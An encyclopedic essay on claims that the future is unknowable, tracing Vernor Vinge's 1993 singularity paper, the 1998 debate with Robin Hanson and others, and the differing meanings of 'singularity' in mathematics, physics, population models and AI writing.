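# Claims that the future is unknowable, and whether useful inquiry can build on them

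## Vernor Vinge's claim and the debate it started

An unknowability claim is the claim that people cannot know some part of the future, as opposed to not knowing it yet. The best-known modern example concerns the technological singularity, a proposed turning point in the history of technology. Some writers use the term to mean very fast change, some the arrival of superintelligence (a mind that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task), and some a limit to prediction. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, used it in all these senses without distinguishing them in a short paper of 1993, and much of the later debate about whether anyone can predict what follows a singularity has been over his claims.

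### The 1993 paper

Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion column in the magazine *Omni* as his first printed piece on the idea. He gave the full statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an invited talk at a symposium on speculative technology in Ohio in March 1993, published in the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; links between people and machines might become so close that the users counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. The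 first three depended largely on better hardware, and his main ground for the date was the steady improvement of hardware over the previous decades.

Vinge called the event a singularity because, once it comes, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He used the phrase "an opaque wall across the future" more narrowly, to describe what writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate technology carefully, had begun to feel when they set stories in the future. They could once put the incomprehensible millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations led to it soon. This testimony from one line of work carries some weight, because few people had tried harder to imagine what lies beyond the singularity, but it does not show that the difficulty is permanent.

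Vinge based his claim on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests changes in the real world, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines able to run such simulations even faster would surpass us by a comparable margin and create more intelligent successors at ever shorter intervals.

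Taken alone, this argument is about speed, and a fast process can be perfectly predictable. A demolition charge goes off in a fraction of a second, but engineers calculate the result beforehand. To argue that the future is unknowable, Vinge also needed a distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at a higher clock speed, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might still not produce one human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Yet even in the paper that made his claim famous, he did not treat the future as completely unknowable. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. He still predicted that such minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem.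 He held that thinking about them would yield "our best guesses" about the world after the singularity.

Vinge's paper quotes and builds on two earlier statements. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people had known it could not go on. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good called the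 first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, and that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. Vinge also added the idea that nobody living before the runaway can know what will follow it. Ulam's sentence is about human life changing past recognition, and Good's argument describes a mechanism, but neither quoted passage is about knowledge.

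### The exchange of 1998

Two years after the paper, Vinge stated his claim more strongly. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired* magazine, Kelly (1995) asked what "singularity" meant to him, and Vinge said he used the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He was also looser about the date, saying that if his ideas were right, the singularity would happen within fifty years.

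The economist Robin Hanson, then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the idea had attracted thousands of conversations but hardly any sustained criticism. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, names 34 people he invited to comment on it. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson were invited but did not take part. Thirteen people did, including Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the novelist David Brin and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Each could write up to 1,500 words, according to the announcement, Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*. Vinge replied to them all, and from 6 to 19 September anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would transform the human condition. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity discussion has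 begun*, opened it by asking participants to make clear which claims they were debating before they got too far.

The replies contain a small surprise. In earlier conversations, Vinge wrote, the usual objection had been that nobody could build a machine equal to a human mind. These commentators objected most often to something else, the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson complained that the word had become a "mental block" for people who might otherwise think seriously about the future. Vinge answered by boiling his position down to two points:

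1. The creation of superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years.
2. Its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

The second point is more modest than the interview phrase "completely unknowable", which is absolute and covers everything past the singularity. It makes a comparison about progress and allows for degrees, so someone could accept it and still expect to predict a good deal. Vinge himself distinguished a "mild form" of the claim, which he still thought very credible, from a strong version. He wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong version, but he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher minds at least in a general way. He had found that view more and more plausible over the previous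 five or ten years.

Hanson took this as a retreat. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, posted on 7 September, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and moved the dispute to dates. He argued that most thoughtful people would grant that a billion years of further technology might produce superhuman minds and a world that is very hard to envision. Vinge's radical step was to predict the same change after only a few decades, and over only a few years. In one of the messages that survive in Finney, Hanson, Vinge and colleagues (1998), *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Hanson gives up trying to pin the claim down ("O.K. Uncle") and concludes that by "singularity" Vinge seems to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans.

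Hanson had probably been too generous about Vinge's position on knowledge. After retiring from San Diego State University, Vinge told the interviewer Blaschke that for anyone living before the singularity the world after it is "intrinsically unknowable". Brand writes in *Non-Singularity scenarios* that Vinge began a 2007 talk on how the singularity might fail to happen by affirming that a singularity with an unknowable far side was still the most likely outcome. A year later, in an interview that Orban has republished in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he believed more firmly than most people that we cannot see beyond the singularity, and compared us to goldfish. He used the milder wording in the weeks when he had thirteen critics to answer. Anyone who attacks or defends "Vinge's claim" therefore has to say which version they mean.

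### Predictions, probabilities, models and scenarios

Whether the claim rules out a statement about the future depends on the kind of statement. Four kinds matter here, and the singularity debate includes examples of each.

A point prediction names one outcome, usually with a date, and that outcome either happens or doesn't. Vinge's thirty-year prediction is close to a point prediction, but he predicted "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence, and people could have the means for years without using them or knowing they had them.

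A probability forecast attaches a number to each possible outcome. Good made a rough one in 1965 when he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which means a chance of more than 50 percent. Nobody built one, but this does not refute him as it would refute a point prediction, because a probability forecast allows for either outcome. Testing such forecasts requires collecting many of them and checking whether events given a 60 percent chance happen about 60 percent of the time. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is a probability forecast without a number. His "I'll be surprised" could mean a chance of one in five or one in fifty. He also gave no numbers when he ranked the possibilities on the mailing list in September 1998. He put a very sudden takeoff first and no singularity at all second, the latter because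 people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. The gradual amplification of human intelligence by computers tied for third with a gentle merging of people and machines into something like a global organism.

A model is a simplified description of how some things depend on others, from which one can work out consequences. Vinge based his date on a trend line, the simplest kind of model, and he also said we would have to discard our models. In 1998 he explained this claim in a way that weakened it. He said he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics for a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. This weaker claim allows that somebody might find such a description.

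Hanson tried to extract a model from the argument about speed. He paraphrased it as the claim that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved, and saw two immediate problems if progress is measured by economic growth. First, growth had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years, until a century ago, while human brains ran no faster. Second, computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on growth. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter, and that their effect might appear only above some threshold. Neither side settled the point, but evidence could bear on it, unlike the claim that the future is "completely unknowable". Yudkowsky, who thought Vinge was correct, also asked for a model. In a message that Hanson (1998) quoted, he said that for debate to occur, someone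 had to flesh out Vinge's statements with a specific model whose assumptions people could challenge.

A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, offered without the claim that it will happen. Vinge liked scenarios, though he admitted that his own contradicted one another. He thought they could suggest symptoms to watch for and the safest strategies. In one example, it is 2050, no singularity has come, and an analyst has to explain why this was obvious all along. Vinge invented a law that might explain it, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold gain in hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do. In that future, every attempt at a very large system fails badly. The example gave Vinge a present-day sign to watch for, which was how programmers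 built their systems. If they went on using deterministic "software engineering", he would bet on the Counterpoint. He thought a singularity was more likely if the most powerful systems came to depend on non-deterministic methods closer to biology, so that within ten or fifteen years people could best describe them in animal terms.

Most people would grant that nobody can make reliable point predictions about a world with superhuman minds, just as nobody can about next year's share prices. The claim that no probability forecast could beat a blind guess is much stronger, and the claim that no model of any kind would still apply is stronger again. Scenarios would still be usable even if all three claims were true, because they are not presented as knowledge.

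### The dates, and what remains in dispute

Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence in his sense of the term. His wider range ends in 2030. More than a dozen years after the paper, he told Reason that he stood by it, but added that the singularity might not happen at all. As of December 2026, AI outperforms nearly everyone at some of the hardest intellectual work but falls short at more ordinary tasks. Informed people disagree widely about how far it is from superhuman intelligence.

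If superhuman minds arrive on Vinge's schedule, that would bear out the first of his two points but leave open the second, the unknowability claim. That claim raises two questions, whether it is true in its mild or strong form and whether inquiry can use it. The answer to the second question does not simply follow from the answer to the first. In his 1998 reply to Hanson, for example, Vinge wrote that his intuition was that superhumans would be unknowable, but also that, if the transition turned out to be slow, speculating about what they might be like was "a matter of life and death".

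## What "singularity" means in mathematics, physics, population studies and AI

Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" from sciences that give it exact meanings, few of which concern knowledge. In notes for a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) gave two reasons for his choice. The first was that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity disappears, though nothing need become infinite there. The second was that a singularity in physics is a place where the rules change profoundly and what comes beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Only the comparison with physics bears on the claim that the future is unknowable, and physics supports that claim less well than he suggested.

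### Mathematics

Arguments about growth mostly turn on the finite-time singularity, a point at which a quantity in a mathematical model becomes infinite at a definite date. The simplest equation that produces one is

dx/dt = x²

which means that x grows at a rate equal to its own square. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives −1/x = t − T, where the starting value of x fixes the constant T. Solving for x gives

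x = 1/(T − t)

As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks towards zero and x grows past every finite number. If x is 0.01 in year 0, then T is year 100. x doubles in the first 50 years, again in the next 25, again in the next 12.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into one century.

Exponential growth has no singularity. Its equation is dx/dt = x, its solution is a constant times e^t, and each doubling takes as long as the one before. The quantity becomes enormous but stays finite on every date. No date on the curve is special, and the "knee" where the curve seems to turn upwards moves when the graph's scale changes.

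In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, covers both cases with one growth law, X′ = gX^φ. If φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date, and if φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Some economists rule out values of φ above 1 because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg replied that a model can describe present growth well even if it doesn't hold forever.

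Very similar equations can produce the two kinds of growth. Sandberg compares X′ = (1 + log X)X, which never reaches infinity, with X′ = (1 + (log X)²)X, which does. If both start from X = 1 at time 0, the first has grown to 5.6 at time 1 and the second to only 4.7. At time 1.57, the first has reached about 45 and the second is infinite. With errors of 20 percent in historical records, it would have been hard to tell the two apart at time 1.

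None of this makes anything unknowable. The equation dx/dt = x² determines T and the value of x at every moment before it. At T the equation gives no value, and after T it gives negative numbers, which make no sense for a population or a stock of knowledge. This is a limit of one equation, and another description may work from T onward.

Vinge never used "singularity" to mean that something becomes infinite. In his 1998 replies, he agreed that the word's greatest weakness was suggesting this, and he rather liked a critic's alternative, "the transcendence". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil also expected vast but finite quantities. He put the computing capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second.

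### Physics: singularities and horizons

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the calculated density and curvature at the centre of a black hole become infinite. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory fails there and that a quantum theory of gravity will have to replace it. Sandberg points out that Newton's older theory also has singularities that mark its limits.

A black hole's singularity is different from its event horizon, the boundary from behind which nothing, not even light, can escape. General relativity works at the horizon, and if the black hole is large enough, an astronaut who falls through should notice nothing special. People outside receive no signals with which to check the theory's account of what happens behind the horizon, whereas they have no adequate theory of what happens at the singularity.

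Vinge's metaphor mixes singularities with event horizons. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his 1983 column in *Omni*, which likens the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole" and calls both impenetrable. The singularity is at the centre, but the horizon hides the inside from view. Vinge's later sentence about discarding our models describes a singularity, while his walls across the future are closer to horizons. LessWrong's wiki entry *Event Horizon Thesis* still mixes the two. It says that we cannot see past the singularity just as we cannot see past an event horizon, and then quotes Vinge's sentence about models.

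Neither half of the metaphor implies permanent ignorance on its own. No signal reaches us from any future event, including next week's weather, so the absence of signals from beyond the singularity does not set it apart. Forecasters always have to work from theory and present evidence. Our theories may fail, but failed theories can be replaced. To conclude that the future is "unknowable", Vinge also needs the premise that no theory a human could grasp would work. The black hole metaphor does not support that premise, though his examples of dogs and goldfish are meant to.

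Kurzweil used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He granted that people with present-day brains will find it hard to see past the historical singularity, but noted that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without visiting one. They could do so only because they had a well-tested theory of gravity, and nobody has a comparably well-tested theory of superhuman minds.

The Extropians list also discussed an everyday kind of horizon, the line that recedes as a traveller walks towards it. In a message that Hanson forwarded on 19 September 1998, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would properly see the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and doubted that anyone would remain the same person through it. He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child.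 His concession considerably limits the claim that the future is unknowable. A receding horizon hides things only from people who stay where they are, so what lies past the singularity would be unknown to unaugmented humans but perhaps quite familiar to whoever came after them.

### Maxwell's singular points

Physics has another use of the word, which does concern prediction. In *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* (1873), the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a system stable if a tiny difference in its present state makes only a tiny difference later, and unstable if it can make a large difference within a finite time. He argued that nobody can predict an unstable system's future from only approximate knowledge of its present state. He called the places where this instability occurs singular points. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside,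 a spark that sets a forest alight, and a "little word which sets the world a fighting".

One of Maxwell's examples is a ray of light passing through certain crystals. A small change in the direction in which the ray enters normally causes a small change in the direction in which it leaves. But close to either of the crystal's two special axes, a small change in the incoming ray causes a large change in the outgoing one. Maxwell expected more complicated things to have far more points where small changes have large effects, and humans to have more than any lower organism.

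This limit on prediction is real but narrow. An observer may be unable to say which valley the balanced rock will fall into, but can say that it will fall downhill and can name the valleys. Maxwell also thought that singular points are isolated and "form no appreciable fraction of the continuous course of our existence". He concluded that people can often predict the conduct of crowds from statistics and that of individuals from their settled character. Later work on chaos showed that instability is more common than he thought, since some systems, such as the weather, are unstable nearly all the time. Even in these systems, averages such as a region's climate are often predictable.

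His remark on gun-cotton, an explosive, has held up better. Chemists did not know exactly what made it explode. They looked for a kind that had never exploded under stated conditions, even with small irregularities in how people made and stored it, rather than putting most of their effort into predicting when a given batch would explode. They could do this useful work without being able to forecast an explosion.

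Transpolitica counts Maxwell among the forerunners of the technological singularity and concludes that people should act before they lose control of events. This fits Maxwell's view that all great human achievements depend on using singular states when they occur. But a singular point in his sense requires neither fast growth nor superior intelligence, and many have occurred in history.

### Population: the doomsday formula

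In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an equation of the explosive kind in the journal *Science*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. The three suggested that humans might be different, because they can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so that a larger population might cope better and grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and obtained

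N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the curve 1/(T − t). The typical error was about 7 percent, which is very good for two thousand years of rough estimates. The fraction .87 of a year corresponds to 13 November, so the formula put infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, and nobody needed to take the exact day seriously.

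For 2020 the denominator is 6.87^0.99, or about 6.74, and the formula gives about 27 billion people. The real figure was about 7.8 billion. The failure happened in stages, as a comparison with rounded United Nations estimates shows:

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
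| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

This explains why writers date the failure differently. Sandberg says that population has not fitted the curve since 1970, about when the growth rate began to fall. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Stuart Umpleby published a paper in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* says population left the curve around 2000. Population had started above the curve, so it took about 25 years of slowing growth to fall below it. Anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the formula still worked long after its central assumption had failed.

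The blog post attributes the model's failure to its omission of finite resources. That is a fair criticism of any curve that goes to infinity, but a shortage of resources did not slow population growth. Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, while most of the world was getting richer and living longer.

A model by the economist Michael Kremer, published in 1993, shows where that choice enters. In Sandberg's summary, output is Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), where L is population, A is technology and α is a number between 0 and 1 (land, in effect, is fixed). Kremer adds two assumptions:

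1. Output per person, Y/L, stays at subsistence level, because any surplus turns into more people.
2. Technology improves at the rate A′ = BLA, where B is a constant, because more people have more ideas and build on the ideas they already have.

Under the first assumption L^α is proportional to A^(1−α), so the growth rate of population is (1 − α)/α times the growth rate of technology. Under the second, technology grows at the rate BL. Putting these together gives

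L′ = [B(1 − α)/α]L²

which is the equation dx/dt = x² with a constant in front. Kremer found that over most of history, population had indeed grown at a rate proportional to its size. The model stops fitting when the first assumption does, as incomes rise far above subsistence and parents no longer turn the surplus into larger families.

The doomsday formula did not imply that anything was unknowable, and was arguably too definite. Population cannot become infinite, so any reader in 1960 could infer that growth would depart from the curve before 2026. The formula did not show how, since either a catastrophe or smaller families would have ended the trend. Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted people to control the birth rate, and calculated that a stable population would require families of a little more than two children. The world average is now about 2.2 children per woman, although most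 countries' birth rates fell without the control mechanism that von Foerster's group had in mind.

### AI and futures writing

Writers on the future of technology have used the word for all of these ideas and several more. Sandberg collected nine meanings, with examples of who held them:

- A. Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it (Kurzweil, John Smart).
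- B. Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of the next technology (Gary Flake).
- C. Intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop (Good, Yudkowsky).
- D. Emergence of superintelligence: someone creates minds that are smarter than human ones (the Singularity Institute).
- E. Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from what we now know (Vinge).
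- F. Phase transition: the world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance when posthumans or machines succeed humanity (Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen).
- G. Complexity disaster: closer connections bring larger gains and more instability, until a crisis changes how the system works (Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West).
- H. Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and starts to slow down (Theodore Modis).
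- I. Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think this plausible.

Only E is a claim about knowledge. If anything, H implies that prediction gets easier, since a curve that is levelling off is easier to extrapolate. A model of AI that contains an infinity can still make definite predictions that could be proved wrong. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff assumed in 1985 that computing power would double faster as machines joined the community of computer scientists. In Sandberg's worked version, the time from near-human AI to infinity is less than 5 years at the highest of three rates of spending on AI, about 11 years at a tenth of that rate, and more than 21 years at a hundredth.

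Sandberg reports hardly any models for E. The one he describes, by Kay Hamacher, is of a market in which supply and demand set the price in repeated steps. For some supply and demand curves the steps become chaotic, and a small error about today's price grows exponentially until forecasts are worthless. This gives "prediction horizon" a testable meaning, the time beyond which forecasts of a given question are no better than a stated baseline. The horizon varies by question and can exist without a superhuman mind.

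Bostrom distinguished three meanings in his contribution to the 1998 discussion. Verticality meant that technology at some point develops extremely fast, Superintelligence that someone creates superhuman minds, and Unpredictability that beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. He thought that Vinge believed all three but could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true and the future stayed predictable, it was unclear whether there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. Bostrom regarded this as a question about words, but he thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition. Transpolitica still does so, in a four-part definition that ends with outcomes "practically impossible to foresee", which rules out a predictable singularity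 by definition. Vinge replied to Bostrom that Verticality was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

The three can also occur separately. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises at a steady rate and passes a fixed human level. That would be Superintelligence without Verticality. Something like Verticality has already happened without Superintelligence. Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Hamacher's prices are unpredictable although neither of the other two conditions holds.

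By 2009, in *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom used "singularity hypothesis" only for extremely rapid growth that carries humanity abruptly into a posthuman condition. He treated the claim that this will happen soon as separate. He also wrote that predictability is a matter of degree and need not decline as we look further ahead. For example, it may be hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to say that she will have reached her destination after five.

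Yudkowsky (2007) divided singularity thinking into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The core claim of the Event Horizon school is that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what such a mind would do requires being as smart as it is. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school is that smarter minds can create still smarter minds. Its strong claim is that this feedback loop rapidly reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

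Yudkowsky found that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to the year 2099 contradicts the other two schools. The Event Horizon school holds that nobody can make such a forecast, and the Intelligence Explosion school holds that progress will outpace the old curve. These two schools also conflict with each other, because predicting a rapid rise to superintelligence means predicting what smarter-than-human minds will do. A milder Event Horizon claim, that people can foresee the rise but not what the resulting minds will want or build, would avoid this conflict.

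Yudkowsky wrongly stated that Vinge coined the term "singularity". Vinge credited von Neumann with the earliest use he knew of. But Yudkowsky's demand that a thesis have premises and a conclusion, as well as a definition, is a good test for the looser uses that followed.

### The word in 2025 and 2026

According to Transpolitica, Singularity University, which has offered courses since 2008, uses the word to mean little more than the disruption of an industry by a fast-improving technology, as when digital cameras replaced film. In AI the best-known recent user is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Whether or not Fortune is right, the phrase describes a point of no return, not a limit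 on what can be foreseen, since Altman went on to say what AI would contribute to the world. He also found the process "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

The idea of a gentle singularity is older than his essay. Vinge applied the word "gentle" to his global-organism scenario in a 1998 message forwarded by Hanson. He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said this version happened centuries ago. If the change is slow enough, people can disagree about whether it has already happened.

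The term "singularity" has no agreed measurable threshold in AI, as Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, and Altman's own statements illustrate the problem. In July 2026, ABC News reported his claim that the singularity had arrived (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). On a podcast released on 6 December, according to Sanders, he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity". He had thus placed it first in the past or present and then in the near future, within eighteen months. Without an agreed threshold, no observation could show which statement was right.

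In the December interview, Altman did address prediction, saying it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. He still named nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold among the things he expected. He also argued that governments will have to limit how far models may surpass people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Whereas Vinge treated unpredictability as a consequence of superhuman intelligence, Altman treats it as a danger that grows with the gap between machines and people and that policy could limit.

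| Sense | Claim | Does unpredictability follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-time singularity | A quantity in a model becomes infinite at a definite date | No. The model gives every value before that date and then stops applying |
| Singularity in general relativity | Calculated density and curvature become infinite | Only for people who have no better theory |
| Event horizon | No signal escapes from behind a boundary | No. Outsiders lack evidence, but the theory still applies |
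| Maxwell's singular point | A tiny cause decides between very different outcomes | Yes, as to which outcome occurs, unless measurements are perfect. The possible outcomes may still be known |
| Doomsday formula | Population grows faster the larger it is | No. The formula gives definite forecasts, which proved wrong |
| Accelerating change (A, B) | Technology speeds up its own growth | No. The strong version says that people can predict dates |
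| Intelligence explosion (C) | Smarter systems build still smarter ones | Not from the speed alone |
| Superintelligence (D) | Someone creates minds that far surpass ours | Only if people cannot predict such minds, which needs its own argument |
| Prediction horizon (E) | People cannot predict what comes after a certain point | Yes, by definition, so the claim needs support from elsewhere |
| Phase transition or complexity disaster (F, G) | The world reorganises, or a crisis changes how it works | In part. Old trends fail, but a model of the transition may still hold |
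| Inflexion point (H) | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | No. Extrapolation becomes easier |
| Infinite progress (I) | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast | No, for the same reason as with any finite-time singularity |
| Altman's usage, 2025–2026 | AI is passing, or about to pass, a point of very rapid improvement | Not necessarily. He thinks limits on AI could keep the future predictable |

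## Kinds of unknowability, and which of them can be proved

"Unknowable" is as elastic a word as "singularity". People who apply it to the future may mean any of five things, and each normally rules out more than the one before:

1. Nobody knows yet. From 1859 until November 2026, mathematicians did not know whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was true.
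2. Nobody can predict the details, but people can give probabilities. A casino cannot predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it knows the odds well enough to live off them.
3. Nobody can give probabilities that they could defend to a sceptic.
4. Nobody could understand it, even if someone showed it to them.
5. Nobody can know it in principle, however much evidence, time and intelligence they have.

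"Nobody knows yet" is on the list only for contrast, since it is not an unknowability claim. In 1998, Bostrom called Unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that people not only lack the knowledge but cannot get it.

The order of the list is rough, because something can be incomprehensible or unknowable in one respect and quite predictable in another. A beginner who cannot follow a grandmaster's moves can still bet safely on the grandmaster to win. On the standard view of quantum physics, nobody can know in advance when a particular radioactive atom will decay, yet physicists know the probabilities very precisely.

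### How little a prediction needs

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, also took part in the 1998 discussion. He read Vinge's "unknowable" as "unpredictable" and argued that prediction doesn't require certainty, only grounds for giving different futures different probabilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would.

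Information theory shows how low this bar is. If n outcomes are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂(n) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Suppose that there are ten equally likely outcomes and that some law of physics rules out six of them. The forecaster gains

log₂(10) − log₂(4) ≈ 3.32 − 2 = 1.32 bits

or slightly more than the answer to one such question. The chance of guessing the outcome rises from one in ten to one in four. The forecaster still cannot say what will happen, but for the future to be completely unpredictable the gain would have to be zero.

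The calculation depends on how someone has divided the future into ten outcomes, and on the assumption that they are equally likely. Ruling things out depends on neither, so a person who refuses to give any probabilities can still cross six possibilities off a list.

Nielsen thought that physics and computer science could supply many such exclusions. Special relativity implies that a faster-than-light signal could carry messages into the past, which is one good reason to think that no machine will ever send such a signal. In 1982 two groups of researchers found that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. They used only elementary facts known since the 1920s, so someone could have derived this limit on all future technology half a century earlier. Nielsen conceded that constraints like these are arguably not very interesting, and he was not sure that anyone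 could say much about future social, political or economic institutions. His argument shows that the future is not "completely unknowable", but it leaves open how much people can predict of what they care about.

Nielsen treated "unknowable" as "unpredictable", which also set aside the question of understanding. Bostrom addressed that question by separating abstract knowledge of a future from a feel for what living in it would be like. If people learned that the beings who will run the world want to fill it with as much pleasure as possible, they would know what those beings were going to use matter for. They might still be unable to calculate which physical structures produce the most pleasure, and might have no idea what that pleasure would feel like. Bostrom accepted that in this last sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but denied that this would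 prevent ordinary humans from usefully predicting much of what posthumans think and do. Similarly, a young demographer can forecast how many people will be over eighty in 2050 without any feel for being eighty.

Being unable to follow something is also different from being unable to learn whether it is true. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, his company's AI. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the AI's explanation alone exceeds 250,000 pages, which would take almost fourteen years to read at fifty pages a day. TechSpot, in the headline of *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen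 to AI* (2026), called the proof unreadable to humans. Yet within a day independent mathematicians had used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. Five days after the announcement, a version of 76,000 lines was available, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed by computer. The main obstacle to reading the first version had been its length, which people and machines can reduce. Anyone who claims that something would be incomprehensible even if shown has to argue that the obstacle is of another kind.

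### When nobody can defend a probability

Two economists gave the classic accounts of a future without probabilities. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An insurer with records of thousands of house fires faces risk, because the records show how often houses burn. A founder selling something nobody has sold before faces uncertainty.

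Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to show what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and even the weather is only moderately so. But he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time, when a new invention would become obsolete, or the position of private wealth-owners in 1970.

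Keynes was trying to explain why investment is so unstable. People have to act, so they behave as if they had calculated the likely gains and losses. They assume the present is a better guide to the future than experience has shown it to be, take current prices as a correct summary of what is coming, and copy one another. Because so little supports these conventions, they can collapse without warning.

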